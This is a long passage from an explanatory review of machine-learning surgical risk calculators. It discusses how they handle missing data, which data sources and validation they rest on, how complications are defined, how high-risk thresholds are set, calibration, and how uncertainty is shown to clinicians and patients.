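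An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model predicts wound infection from albumin alone and was trained on 10,000 patients. Infections occurred in 300 of the 2,000 patients with low albumin (15%), 360 of the 6,000 with normal albumin (6%), and 60 of the 2,000 with no result (3%). Results were missing mostly because the patients were fit and nobody saw a need to test them. A new patient arrives from another hospital, where a test found low albumin, but the result has not come with her. The model would have given her a risk of 15% if it had the result.

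| Rule for the blank | What the model does | Her predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median imputation | Fills in the middle value of all measured results, which is normal | 6% |
| "Missing" category | Treats her like the 2,000 patients with no result | 3% |
| Built-in handling | Groups blanks with the results they most resembled in training, here the normal ones | About 5% |

All three rules make her look safer than she is. With median imputation, the screen might also show a normal albumin value, which a surgeon would mistake for a real measurement. The "missing" category gives her the lowest predicted risk of the three because it treats her as one of the fit patients whom nobody tested. For a patient who is fit and untested, the "missing" category gives the correct risk of 3%, while median imputation doubles it to 6%.

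The built-in method combines the blanks with the normal results, which gives 420 infections among 8,000 patients. It doesn't fill in a value that a surgeon could question. A real model with hundreds of trees may group the same blank with the low results in some trees and with the normal results in others.

The 2026 MySurgeryRisk model replaces missing numbers with the median and uses a "missing" category for variables such as race. A patient with no creatinine on record would therefore be given the median creatinine, even when the model is predicting kidney injury. Kowadlo and colleagues used the median in one type of model and another type's built-in handling of missing values, and the two performed about equally well. This is somewhat reassuring for the average patient, but two models with the same AUROC can still predict quite different risks for a patient with missing values.

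Missing values have had odd effects in real models too. In the Israeli study, a model that predicted leaks after surgery appeared to assign a higher risk to patients with any albumin result than to those with none. A surgeon who ordered the test as a precaution could see the score rise even if the result was normal.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found a similar problem that previous users of a pneumonia dataset had not noticed. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not recorded normal rates, and the dataset showed each blank as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so a model trained on the data had no examples of normal rates and predicted a raised risk of death for anyone in that range. The model would work well enough as long as staff left normal rates blank, but if they began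 to record them, it would overestimate the risk for healthy patients.

Clinicians disagree about how a tool should handle missing values, but some want to know when it has filled one in. In *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) surveyed clinicians at French trauma centres, most of them in anaesthesia or intensive care, and received 55 responses, only 20 of them complete. Respondents saw simple models that predicted severe blood loss for a patient with a missing value. When the survey filled in the average haemoglobin of other patients, almost all of the 23 who answered said that it did not help. "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value," one wrote. Yet averages were among the methods respondents chose most often when they ranked the options, so this objection may not be very firm.

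Another respondent said that a filled-in value "should be clearly indicated, ideally with the associated uncertainty". For the patient from the other hospital, a tool could report that her albumin value is missing and that her risk is 6% if albumin is normal and 15% if it is low. The surgeon would then know a blood test is worth ordering.

### Few inputs or a fuller picture

Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, found that clinicians wanted a small number of objective inputs, and that some distrusted the ASA class because they considered it subjective. The Florida doctors wanted MySurgeryRisk to account for frailty, social circumstances and whether patients take their medication. Anaesthetists there also asked for information about nutrition and blood management. It is hard to meet all of these requests with a short list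 of objective measurements.

A short list of variables saves time when clinicians have to type everything in. An automatic tool can use many more without taking up their time, and the Pittsburgh model uses 368. But a surgeon can check a dozen entries against what the patient says, which nobody will do for 368. Each entry in a short list tends to count for more, though, so one mistake can change the score more.

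Adding more variables does not necessarily make a model much more accurate. In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared models with 55, 101 and 135 variables. Going from 55 to 135 raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.86 for sepsis, but left it at 0.78 for wound complications. The model with 101 variables scored only 0.71 for wound complications, which suggests that the choice of variables mattered more than the number. In the Israeli study, models restricted to 8 to 15 known risk factors did about as well as models whose variables were selected from hundreds of candidates. The study covered only 4,004 operations in one department, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the extra variables.

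A longer list of variables does not necessarily give a fuller picture of the patient. Hundreds of variables from the record can still leave out whether someone can climb a flight of stairs. A subjective grade may capture some of what is missing, although two anaesthetists may grade the same patient differently. Rusanov and colleagues used the ASA class as their measure of health because anaesthetists assess the patient directly and can draw on what relatives and other hospitals tell them. An automatic tool could fill in everything else from the record and ask the doctor only how far the patient can walk, which would take much less time than entering 20 facts by hand.

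## Where the data came from and whether the model was tested elsewhere

The Florida surgeon who accepted the NSQIP calculator as a black box relied on published studies, and other doctors whom Davidson and colleagues interviewed thought such evidence had helped make the calculator popular. Validation studies describe the patients whose records the developers used and how closely the predictions matched what happened, but they may not make the calculation easier to follow. One doctor wanted to know, "What is the model based on? And where did the data come from?"

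### Two kinds of explanation

A left ventricular assist device is a pump that surgeons implant in patients with advanced heart failure. Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, interviewed 40 people at six academic medical centres about a machine-learning tool that would predict survival and complications after the implant. They analysed 38 of the interviews, with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators. The tool was still in early development in 2021, and nobody had yet used it on a patient when the interviewees gave their views.

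The patients and physicians in these interviews mostly wanted to know whether the estimates had proved right and whether the data came from relevant patients. They seldom worried about algorithms that nobody can follow, a major concern among ethicists writing about medical AI. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of explainability. Source explainability is information about the data and evidence behind a model, such as a note that the training cohort came from 14 hospitals between 2012 and 2023. Functional explainability is information about how the model computes its output, such as a chart of how much each variable raised one patient's score.

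The physicians asked specific questions about data sources. One would accept only data on the HeartMate 3, a pump model, because a registry that mixes several devices may not describe the one a patient will receive. The same physician's clinic had raised its one-year survival from 75%, then the national average, to 100%, and later averaged in the low 90s. The physician attributed the improvement to changes in how the team managed patients. A model built on national data from before those changes would have been too pessimistic for that clinic, however well its developers had explained the algorithm.

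Three physicians said that a black-box model would not trouble them much, and one of them added that what matters is published results in a good patient population. But many interviewees also wanted to see which variables drive an estimate, and one physician said that it would be hard to go against a "clinical gut decision" without this information. Knowing where a tool's data came from and how it was tested may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to use it at all, but a doctor who disagrees with a particular score may need to know how the model reached it. The tool had not yet contradicted anyone, so doctors would probably ask for this explanation more often in practice than the interviews suggest.

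### What users of a liver score wanted

The VOCAL-Penn score estimates the risk of death and of worsening liver function after surgery in patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). It has more than 15,000 users a year. Khan and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians about it, including 15 liver specialists and 4 gastroenterologists but only 2 surgeons. The results therefore mostly concern doctors who advise on whether a patient can withstand an operation, and provide little evidence about those who perform it.

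The researchers grouped the answers under five themes: efficiency, accessibility, transparency, accuracy and generalisability. The first two are about convenience, such as getting a result in under a minute. Under the other three, clinicians asked which populations the developers had studied, whether the score was more accurate than older ones, and whether it would work for patients unlike those in the original data.

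Several clinicians valued external validation, which means testing a model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. One said that learning the score had been tested in other health systems "made me more confident" in using it. These comments don't show that external validation made the score popular. Nine of the 22 clinicians were regular users, and people who already use a tool can easily give a respectable reason for using it. Major medical societies had also included the score in their guidelines, which may have persuaded more doctors than the validation studies did.

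The developers built the score from the records of the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients are mostly men. One clinician said women were underrepresented and asked for further validation with more of them. Another said the large number of patients behind the score won over many colleagues. But a large cohort can still include too few women to show how well the score works for them. For example, if a cohort of 10,000 patients includes 300 women and 15 of them die after surgery, the observed death rate for women is 5%, but with so few deaths the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The score could be badly wrong for women without noticeably affecting its results for the whole cohort.

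### Patients who never had the operation

One Florida focus group objected that the data behind MySurgeryRisk covered only people who had surgery. One participant said that a doctor who wants help deciding whether to operate also needs to know "what happened for all the patients who didn't have surgery". The heart-pump physicians independently raised the same objection. One explained that the national registries include only patients whom a hospital has already chosen for a pump.

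An invented example shows how this selection can distort a risk estimate. Suppose 200 frail patients are candidates for an operation. Surgeons operate on the 50 fittest, and 5 of them (10%) die. If the surgeons had also operated on the other 150, 45 of those patients (30%) would have died. The death rate for the whole group would then have been 50 in 200, or 25%.

A model built from the hospital's surgical records would learn only from the 50 patients chosen for surgery. If the surgeons had chosen them by watching how they walked into the clinic, and nobody had recorded it, the model could not distinguish between the 200 patients and would give each of them a 10% risk. If staff had recorded walking speed, the model could in principle learn that slower patients do worse, but only from the 50 fittest, few of whom walked slowly.

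In a real hospital nobody would know the 30% figure, because it describes operations that never took place. External validation reveals the problem only when the other hospital selects patients differently. Suppose a second hospital has the same 200 candidates and operates on 150 of them, the 50 fittest and 100 of the others. It would see 35 deaths, a rate of 23%, where the first hospital's model predicted 10%. Its surgeons might conclude that the model was badly made or that their own results were poor, when the difference came from which patients each hospital chose to operate on. If the second hospital had turned down the same 150 patients as the first, the model's predictions would have matched its results, but they would still have been wrong for those 150 patients.

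Deciding whether to operate also requires an estimate of what happens without surgery. If a frail patient has a 25% risk of dying with the operation and a 40% risk over the same period without it, surgery looks worthwhile. If the risk without the operation is 5%, surgery probably does not look worthwhile, unless it would greatly improve the patient's life. Surgical records contain no information about the risk without surgery.

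Developers could follow every patient from referral, including those whom surgeons turned down and those who declined surgery. This would show how patients fare without an operation, but a simple comparison of the two groups would make surgery look better than it is, because the patients who had no operation were frailer to begin with. It would be easier and more honest to state on the screen that the score applies to patients whom surgeons have already judged fit for the operation. Surgeons could still use the score to plan intensive care or to counsel a patient who is going ahead with surgery, but it would be a poor basis for turning a patient down or persuading a doubtful colleague to operate.

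### From one hospital to fourteen

Ren and colleagues responded to the complaint about single-institution data with their 2026 version of MySurgeryRisk. They started with the records of 1,455,294 people admitted between January 2012 and April 2023 to hospitals in OneFlorida+, a research network of 14 Florida health care institutions. Excluding children, outpatients and people who had not had major surgery left 508,097 hospital encounters from 366,875 patients.

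They then split the encounters by date, using the earliest 70% to build the model, the next 10% to adjust its percentages, and the latest 20% (97,532 encounters) to test it. The AUROC in the test group was 0.92 for acute kidney injury, 0.93 for admission to intensive care, 0.94 for mechanical ventilation and 0.95 for death in hospital. The patient numbers in the three groups add up exactly to the total, which suggests that the model was not tested on anyone whose earlier operation had helped to train it.

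A chronological split is a harder test than a random one because medicine and patients change over time. Between the first group and the last, the share of Hispanic patients rose from 18% to 27%, and the share of operations followed by intensive care rose from 8% to 10%. Ren and colleagues attribute part of the change to the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals gave priority to urgent operations. Ranking patients well after such a disruption is a meaningful result for a model. Whether the model improves on the single-hospital version, which had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91 for similar complications, is harder to judge because the developers also changed how they defined some outcomes.

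The study addresses part of the complaint, since its training data come from more than one hospital. But the developers split the records by date, not by hospital, so the same network supplied both the training patients and the test patients. Suppose most hospitals in the network routinely send patients to intensive care after a certain operation. The model would learn to predict intensive care for that operation, and it would be right about later patients at those hospitals. It would be wrong at a hospital that sends the same patients to an ordinary ward, and a test on later patients from the original network would not reveal this.

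The published results also combine all the hospitals. If a few large ones supplied most of the patients, the overall AUROC could be high even if the model performed poorly at a small one. Ren and colleagues checked performance by sex, race and age, and found it slightly better overall for women, for patients who were not African American and for younger patients. They do not describe a comparable check by hospital.

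A decision tree identified the kinds of patients for whom the model's errors were largest. They included transferred patients, patients with severe metabolic disturbances, and patients having minor procedures with intensive monitoring. The transferred patients matter particularly because a surgeon at a referral centre who asks whether the model works on data from elsewhere may be thinking of them.

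Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about whether their models were externally validated. In the discussion, they write that this version provides the "robust, external validation necessary for surgeons to trust the tool", but in the limitations they write that the models lack external validation. The limitations are right if external validation means testing at hospitals that supplied no training data. A surgeon who trusts tools on the strength of published papers, but reads only the abstract, would get the wrong impression from its claim of "highly generalizable" prediction.

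The Florida doctors who made this complaint worked at the institution that had supplied the original data, so a single-hospital model was arguably the most relevant one available for their own patients. A surgical resident there criticised the NSQIP calculator for nearly the opposite reason, saying that its national database lacked the detail needed to predict what would happen to a specific patient. One of the heart-pump physicians likewise regretted that the available data were not specific to a centre or a surgeon. Doctors seem to want a model trained on broad data that also fits their own hospital. No single training cohort can fully provide both, but developers can build a model on data from many hospitals, and each hospital can then check it on its own patients.

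### Leaving out a whole hospital

Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering the complaint about single-hospital studies in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*. They used records of 35,702 planned operations at three Japanese hospitals to predict whether a patient would have at least one of several serious problems within 30 days, most often an infection. They built a model with data from two of the hospitals and tested it at the third, then repeated this until each hospital had been left out once. They also built models on operations from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on operations from January 2024 to March 2025.

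The models ranked patients nearly as well at hospitals left out of training as they did for later patients. When the models included data from the operation and the six hours after it, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.82 at the left-out hospitals and 0.83 to 0.84 for later patients. Calibration differed more. The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. It was 1.00 to 1.05 for later patients but 0.88 to 0.90 at the left-out hospitals, where the models also tended to overestimate risk.

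The change of hospital probably does not explain the whole difference. When Nishino and colleagues tested the models on a random fifth of patients from all three hospitals, the slope was still only 0.89 to 0.95. Leaving out the largest hospital also removed more than half the data, which would have made the models worse at any hospital. The differences in the models' errors between hospitals are stronger evidence that the hospital matters. The models generally overestimated risk at two hospitals. At the third, two kinds of model were close to ideal, while a logistic regression model had a slope of 1.24, meaning its predictions were not spread out enough.

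All three hospitals belong to the same medical school and work under the same payment system. Their complication rates were similar, from 9.7% to 11.8%. Unrelated hospitals would probably differ more, so Nishino and colleagues call their method "internal-external" rather than full external validation.

| Patients used for the test | What a good result shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the same records | The model has not merely memorised its training patients | Second analysis by Nishino and colleagues |
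| Later patients at the same hospitals | It still works after patients and care have changed | Ren and colleagues, 2026 |
| Everyone at a hospital left out of training | It can work at an unfamiliar hospital in the same group | Main analysis by Nishino and colleagues |
| Patients at hospitals outside the group | It can work where records and practices differ more | Tests of VOCAL-Penn in other health systems |

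The Florida group could apply the third kind of test to the data it already has by building the model on 13 institutions, testing it on the fourteenth, and repeating this for each one. This would take computing time but no new patients, and surgeons would learn much more about generalisability from the 14 results than from one combined AUROC. For a surgeon at one of the 14 institutions, the chronological test is already fairly relevant, because the tool would be predicting outcomes for later patients in the same network. A surgeon in Ohio has more reason to want the 14 separate results, though a test in another state would be better still.

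A tool that performed well elsewhere can still give inaccurate percentages at a new hospital, so Nishino and colleagues recommend recalibrating it locally before use. The hospital runs the tool on its own past patients, compares the predicted risks with the actual complication rate, and adjusts the percentages. If the tool gives 1,000 past patients an average risk of 12% and only 80 of them had the complication, the hospital would lower the predictions until they averaged 8%. Recalibration works less well for rare outcomes. With a death rate of 1%, those 1,000 patients would include about 10 deaths, and a few more or fewer by chance would change the correction considerably.

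Ren and colleagues plan to keep their model fixed for 12 months at a time and then retrain it on the latest data. Retraining should help the model keep up with changes in patients and care, but each new version will differ from the one whose results surgeons have read about, so hospitals would need to repeat their local checks every year.

### How often developers test elsewhere

External validation is uncommon in this field. *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 103 studies of machine-learning models published up to August 2023. About 75% of the models had been validated at a single centre and only 13% externally. The review rated 90% of the studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias, for reasons that included the lack of external validation, unclear selection of patients, and too few complications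 for the number of variables in the model.

*What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies, 62% of which used data from a single centre. The median study had 5,757 patients, and 31 studies had fewer than 500. The other 38% used data from several centres but did not necessarily test a model at a new one, as the 2026 MySurgeryRisk study illustrates. The review's search ended in June 2023, so it covers much the same period as the review by Arina and colleagues. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, published in October 2026, still cites the figures of 75% and 13%.

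More recently, in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to August 2026 and found 45 that used AI to predict infections and related complications, mostly after abdominal surgery. Fifteen had tested their main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators, and how well the models maintained their performance outside the original setting varied. Only nine reported an explicit analysis of calibration, although calibration was the Japanese models' biggest problem at a new hospital.

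The rise from 13% to a third of studies may not be an improvement, because the two reviews counted different things. Arina and colleagues defined external validation as the use of completely independent data, whereas the 15 studies include some that only tested a model on later patients. The 2026 MySurgeryRisk study would qualify under the looser rule. *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition* (2026), a review of models for knee replacement patients, also treats a test on later patients as external validation, and one of the three externally validated models it lists had passed only that kind of test. This broader usage may explain why Ren and colleagues both claimed external validation and said that they lacked it. A surgeon who reads that a model is "externally validated" should therefore check whether the test involved a different hospital.

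*Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (2026) covers 19 prospective studies, including eight randomised trials. External validation was infrequent even in these studies, which followed new patients, and none of them fully met a standard checklist for reporting prediction models. For delirium after heart surgery, *The Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Postoperative Delirium in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) concludes that most models lack rigorous external validation, so their reported performance may be too optimistic.

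Part of the reason is that a hospital testing someone else's model needs the model itself and records in a compatible form, and Arina and colleagues could not obtain the code or data behind most of the publications they reviewed. Dong and colleagues found that 95% of studies used private data and that none used a public dataset designed for perioperative research. Patient privacy is a good reason to withhold records but a much weaker reason to withhold a finished model. Developers who will not release a model publicly can still send it to other hospitals under an agreement and publish the results, including those from hospitals where it did badly.

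## How each complication is defined and what the score means

An outcome definition is the rule for deciding whether a patient counts as having had a complication, including the time window. A hospital testing another hospital's model needs this definition to count how many of its own patients had each complication. A surgeon who reads "acute kidney injury: 12%" needs the same definition to know what the patient has a 12% chance of.

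There is little evidence that surgeons ask for definitions. Davidson and colleagues write in their discussion that describing how each complication is defined would increase trust in MySurgeryRisk. In their account of the sessions, however, participants wanted clearer titles for the complications and more information about score thresholds, and no participant asks for a definition in the published quotations. The inference is fair, because a doctor who cannot tell what "neurological complications" covers lacks a definition, but it is unclear from the interviews how many doctors would read one.

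Something similar happened in Colorado with the Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System (SURPAS), which predicts eight outcomes from eight variables. *Assessment of attitudes towards future implementation* (Lambert-Kerzner, Ford and colleagues, 2018) reports that clinicians asked for definitions of inputs such as the ASA class. The developers then added definitions for some of the outcomes too, although the published list of suggestions does not include a request for them. A better argument for publishing definitions is that the numbers change substantially depending on which definitions are used.

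### Counting kidney injuries

Acute kidney injury has an international definition, the KDIGO criteria. A patient meets the blood test criteria if serum creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within two days, or to at least 1.5 times its baseline within seven. Developers without laboratory results can use the diagnosis codes in hospitals' administrative records instead.

*Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* (Sato, Okada and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnosis codes with creatinine measurements in 7,374 patients at three Japanese hospitals. Of the 663 patients who had a kidney injury by creatinine, only 27 had the code for it. *Improved predictive models for acute kidney injury with IDEA* (Adhikari, Ozrazgat-Baslanti and colleagues, 2019) found in 2,911 Florida patients that the time window also matters, though less.

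| Study | Rule for kidney injury | Patients who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Diagnosis code | 0.5% |
| Sato and colleagues | Rise in creatinine | 9.0% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Rise in creatinine within 3 days | About 34% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Rise in creatinine within 7 days | 40% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Rise in creatinine at any time before discharge | 46% |

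A model trained on the Japanese codes would predict an average risk of 0.5%, and it would look well calibrated if its developers tested it against the same codes. It would also get relative risks wrong. Kidney injury was about three times as common after cardiovascular surgery as after other operations when measured by creatinine, but about 70 times as common when measured by codes. Doctors coded it in 31 of 710 cardiovascular patients and only 4 of the other 6,664.

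Sato and colleagues suggest that codes are missing because Japanese hospitals earn nothing extra for recording kidney injury as a complication, because doctors enter the codes at discharge, when many patients have recovered, and because doctors who are not kidney specialists may overlook mild cases. Codes are probably more complete in countries where they affect payment, but earlier studies outside Japan also found that they missed many cases.

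The Florida rates are much higher mainly because the patients were sicker, with 62% spending more than two days in intensive care. Within that group, the longer window adds cases but also makes the outcome depend on length of stay. A patient who stays for three weeks has many more blood tests that could meet the criteria than one who goes home on day three.

Defining acute kidney injury as a rise in creatinine also requires a rule for choosing the baseline. *Acute kidney injury*, a study of automated detection, applied six such rules to the same records and found between 1,895 and 5,512 cases, depending on the rule. For patients with no earlier result and no known kidney disease, Adhikari and colleagues calculated a baseline by assuming fairly good kidney function. If such a patient's kidney function was actually much worse before surgery, an unchanged creatinine afterwards could count as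 an injury.

Deaths are easier to identify, but the count still depends on the follow-up period. In the 2022 MySurgeryRisk study, Ren and colleagues recorded deaths within 30 days of 1.9% of operations and within 90 days of 3.0%. The 2026 version predicts only death in hospital, so a patient who goes home and dies on day 20 counts as a survivor.

Complications shown on the same screen may also be defined in very different ways. Xue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Machine Learning to Develop and Evaluate Models*, predicted the five complications that Abraham and colleagues later displayed to clinicians in St. Louis. They identified kidney injury from creatinine and dialysis records, pneumonia and blood clots from diagnosis codes, and delirium from a nurse's screening test designed for intensive care. Only 12,919 of the 111,888 patients had that test, and 52.6% of them tested positive.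 A delirium score from this model therefore applies to the kind of patient nurses screen, and would probably be far too high for a fit patient going to an ordinary ward.

### Intensive care as an outcome

The 2022 version of MySurgeryRisk predicted stays of more than 48 hours in intensive care. For the 2026 version, Ren and colleagues dropped the 48-hour minimum and counted any admission. They made the same change for time on a ventilator, because the shared data lacked exact operation times and details of patients' location and breathing equipment. The broader definition would include more admissions among the same patients, but the intensive care rate fell from 28.5% in the 2022 test group to 10% in the 2026 one. The earlier patients all came from one referral hospital, so the difference is weak evidence of whether intensive care became less common.

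Intensive care admission also differs from kidney injury because clinicians decide whether it happens. Blake, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of direct transfer to critical care on mortality*, studied 10,441 emergency operations for bowel cancer at 139 English hospitals. In the middle half of hospitals, the share of patients who went straight from the operating theatre to critical care ranged from 44.6% to 72.4%. Hospitals still varied widely after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

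The Royal College of Surgeons of England recommends transferring emergency patients directly to critical care if their predicted risk of death is at least 5%. Where hospitals follow that advice, a model that predicts critical care admission is partly predicting another risk score. If staff began to book intensive care beds based on MySurgeryRisk's predictions, those predictions would come true partly because staff had acted on them.

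Whether a patient is admitted to intensive care also depends on the supply of beds. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* examined patients on ventilators, not all of them surgical, at 546 Japanese hospitals. Admission rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and 63% of the hospitals had no intensive care beds. Differences between patients explained about 2% of the variation between hospitals. Adding hospital characteristics, especially whether the hospital had any intensive care beds, raised this to 95%.

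The prediction is still useful to a manager planning next week's beds, who wants to know what the hospital will do, including what it does out of habit. But a planned night of monitoring after aortic surgery and an emergency admission after a cardiac arrest both count as intensive care admission, and a family would want to know which one the surgeon means. The distinction may also help explain why the 2026 model makes larger errors for patients who have minor procedures with intensive monitoring.

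### "Any complication"

A composite outcome occurs when a patient has at least one complication from a list. Developers like composites because single complications are often too rare to model. Kowadlo and colleagues, for example, had data on 11,475 Australian admissions but too few cases of cardiac arrest or pulmonary embolism to train a model for either.

Of those admissions, 4,351 (37.9%) had a diagnosis code for at least one complication. The four complications common enough to model separately were kidney failure, arrhythmia, delirium and heart failure, with 1,265 cases between them. At least 71% of the admissions with "any complication" therefore involved none of these four. A surgeon who takes a 40% risk of "any complication" to mean kidney failure or delirium will usually be wrong.

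The percentage also depends on how many complications are on the list. According to Lambert-Kerzner and colleagues, about 13% of patients in the American NSQIP data have a complication within 30 days of major surgery. *Development and validation of machine learning models to identify high-risk surgical patients* reports a rate of about 17% at Duke University's hospitals. The Australian patients had a much higher rate, even though all their operations were planned, which should be safer than a mixture that includes emergencies. Their higher rate probably reflects a broader definition.

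Clinicians in the Colorado focus groups objected to composite outcomes. SURPAS had grouped heart complications with blood transfusion, and urinary infections with wound infections and sepsis. The clinicians asked the developers to separate these complications because staff prevent and treat them differently, and the developers did so. A composite can still help staff decide which patients should see a specialist before surgery, but it doesn't show which complication the specialist should try to prevent.

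### What a red flag means

Many tools flag a patient as high risk when the percentage is above a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. For death in hospital, which occurs in about 0.8% of patients, the 2026 MySurgeryRisk model has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.84.

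In 10,000 patients, those rates give the following counts.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 1,587 | 1,660 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 8,333 | 8,340 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,660 patients with a red flag for death, 73 die, a positive predictive value of about 4%. This means that about 96 in 100 flagged patients survive. The flag is still informative because these patients have more than five times the average risk of death, while patients without a flag have a risk of less than one in 1,000.

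The flag also covers patients with very different risks. Ren and colleagues set each threshold where the sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest (the Youden index). For death, the threshold was a predicted risk of about 1%, so patients with predicted risks of 2% and 40% get the same flag.

The Youden index has a value judgement built into it. Sensitivity is a share of 80 deaths and specificity a share of 9,920 survivors, so identifying one more death raises the index as much as avoiding 124 false alarms. For intensive care admission, which follows about one operation in ten, identifying one more admission raises it as much as avoiding nine false alarms. These ratios depend on how common each outcome is, not on how bad it is or the consequences of a false alarm.

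In a well-calibrated model, this method always puts the threshold close to the average risk. The 2026 thresholds were 4% for ventilation, 9% for intensive care and 10% for kidney injury, all within a few percentage points of the actual rates. So "high risk" here means little more than "above average". One of the Florida residents could only tell patients that they were at "higher risk than average", and hoped that MySurgeryRisk would replace that phrase.

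Developers can instead choose a threshold for a purpose. The Duke team set theirs at a 14.4% risk of any complication, which flags about 35% of operations, twice as many as lead to one. About 36% of the flagged patients have a complication. This threshold suits a hospital that can provide many extra consultations. Kowadlo and colleagues describe a much stricter threshold for kidney failure, at which 62% of flags would be right (the positive predictive value) but the model would find only 12% of cases (the sensitivity).

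These measures are easy to confuse. Kowadlo and colleagues do so when they say that their model would identify 12 of 100 patients with kidney failure, and that about seven of the 12 would actually develop it. All 12 would develop it, since they are among the 100 who do. The 62% is the share of all flagged patients who develop kidney failure, so the model would flag about 19 people to find those 12. If developers can make this mistake, a busy surgeon can too, so counts like those in the table are a safer way to present a flag than two percentages.

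### Whether a surgeon can quote "30%"

Families want to know the percentage risk of death, but the model's AUROC of 0.95 for death shows only that it ranks patients well by risk. Common training methods can distort the percentages while leaving the ranking largely intact.

Developers sometimes give rare outcomes extra weight in training so that the model does not miss them, but this inflates the predicted probabilities. Kowadlo and colleagues used this method and show a patient whose predicted probability of kidney failure was 87%, although only 4.4% of their patients had kidney failure. If the weights made the two groups count equally, each case counted about 22 times as much as a non-case, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 22. Dividing the odds by 22 lowers the probability from 87% to about 24%. Xue and colleagues achieved a similar balance by repeating rare cases in the training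 data. Scores from either method can rank patients well, but a surgeon should not quote them to anyone until the developers have corrected the inflation.

Ren and colleagues calibrated the 2026 model with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the complication rate observed at that score and never gives a higher score a lower percentage. In the test group, the percentages for intensive care and kidney injury were close to the observed rates throughout. Those for ventilation and death were close up to about 40%, but above 50% they were too high.

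The developers suggest that the overprediction may arise because vigilant doctors recognise the sickest patients and save some of them. That is possible, but doctors were presumably also vigilant with the patients used to calibrate the model, so this explanation requires care to have improved since. Small numbers are a simpler explanation. The 52,349 operations used for calibration included only 469 deaths, and few patients can have had a predicted risk above 50%, so a handful of cases could have determined the percentages at the top of the scale.

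A surgeon in the network could therefore quote this model's 30% risk of death with some confidence, but should describe a 70% risk as very high and probably overstated. The error affects few patients, but they are the most likely to decline surgery because of the number. Even a well-calibrated 30% is an average over everyone who gets that score. If half of them had a true risk of 20% and half 40%, the calibration plot would still show no error at 30%.

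### How sure is the model?

A range shows how uncertain a predicted percentage is. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that uncertainty be quantified for all clinical prediction models. Its example is CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries, which estimates that one imaginary patient has a 59% risk of death or severe disability, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is high, so the doctor can treat the patient as high risk. An interval from 8% to 89% would give the doctor almost no information about this patient's risk.

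Uncertainty in a predicted risk matters most when the risk is close to the threshold for a decision. In another example, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The standard calculation gives 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which reverses the decision. A surgeon could reasonably treat both figures as "about 5%" and base the decision on the man's other reasons for or against a biopsy.

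Such an interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of patients. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compared this with uncertainty from two other sources, the developers' modelling choices and differences in how hospitals measure things and whom they treat. It used many models to estimate the risk of ovarian cancer in the same 100 patients, and found that uncertainty from sampling shrank considerably as the training sample grew, while the other two remained large. MySurgeryRisk was trained on 358,216 operations, so a conventional interval around its scores might be very narrow for common kinds of patient, but it would not reflect how the score would change if the developers chose a different baseline for creatinine. Ren and colleagues leave the display of uncertainty to future work.

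Evidence about what clinicians want comes mostly from outside surgery, and it is mixed. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), six of the 14 Australian intensive care clinicians interviewed wanted to see how certain a prediction was. But in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses reacted worse to predictions of urinary infection with simple uncertainty intervals than to predictions without intervals. They found the intervals unclear and of little clinical value.

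The wording may be part of the difficulty. Clinicians interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* kept confusing "confidence" and "uncertainty", but could read both correctly from a plot in which a wider spread meant a less certain estimate. Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were, but one member pointed out that some people would rather not know, especially if only one treatment is available. Riley and colleagues therefore advise against showing this uncertainty to every patient by default.

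### Compared with whom?

Comparing a patient's risk with a baseline or average can also make a percentage easier to interpret. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, healthcare staff who reviewed prototypes preferred risk as a percentage with the baseline risk shown prominently. SURPAS shows clinicians a bar for the patient's risk of each complication and a line for the average patient having the same operation. Of the 18 patients in the Colorado focus groups, 13 preferred a pictograph of 100 figures for their own risk, and patients also asked to see the average for their procedure. *Refining the predictive variables in the "Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System" (SURPAS)* describes the resulting handout, which compares the patient's risk with the national average.

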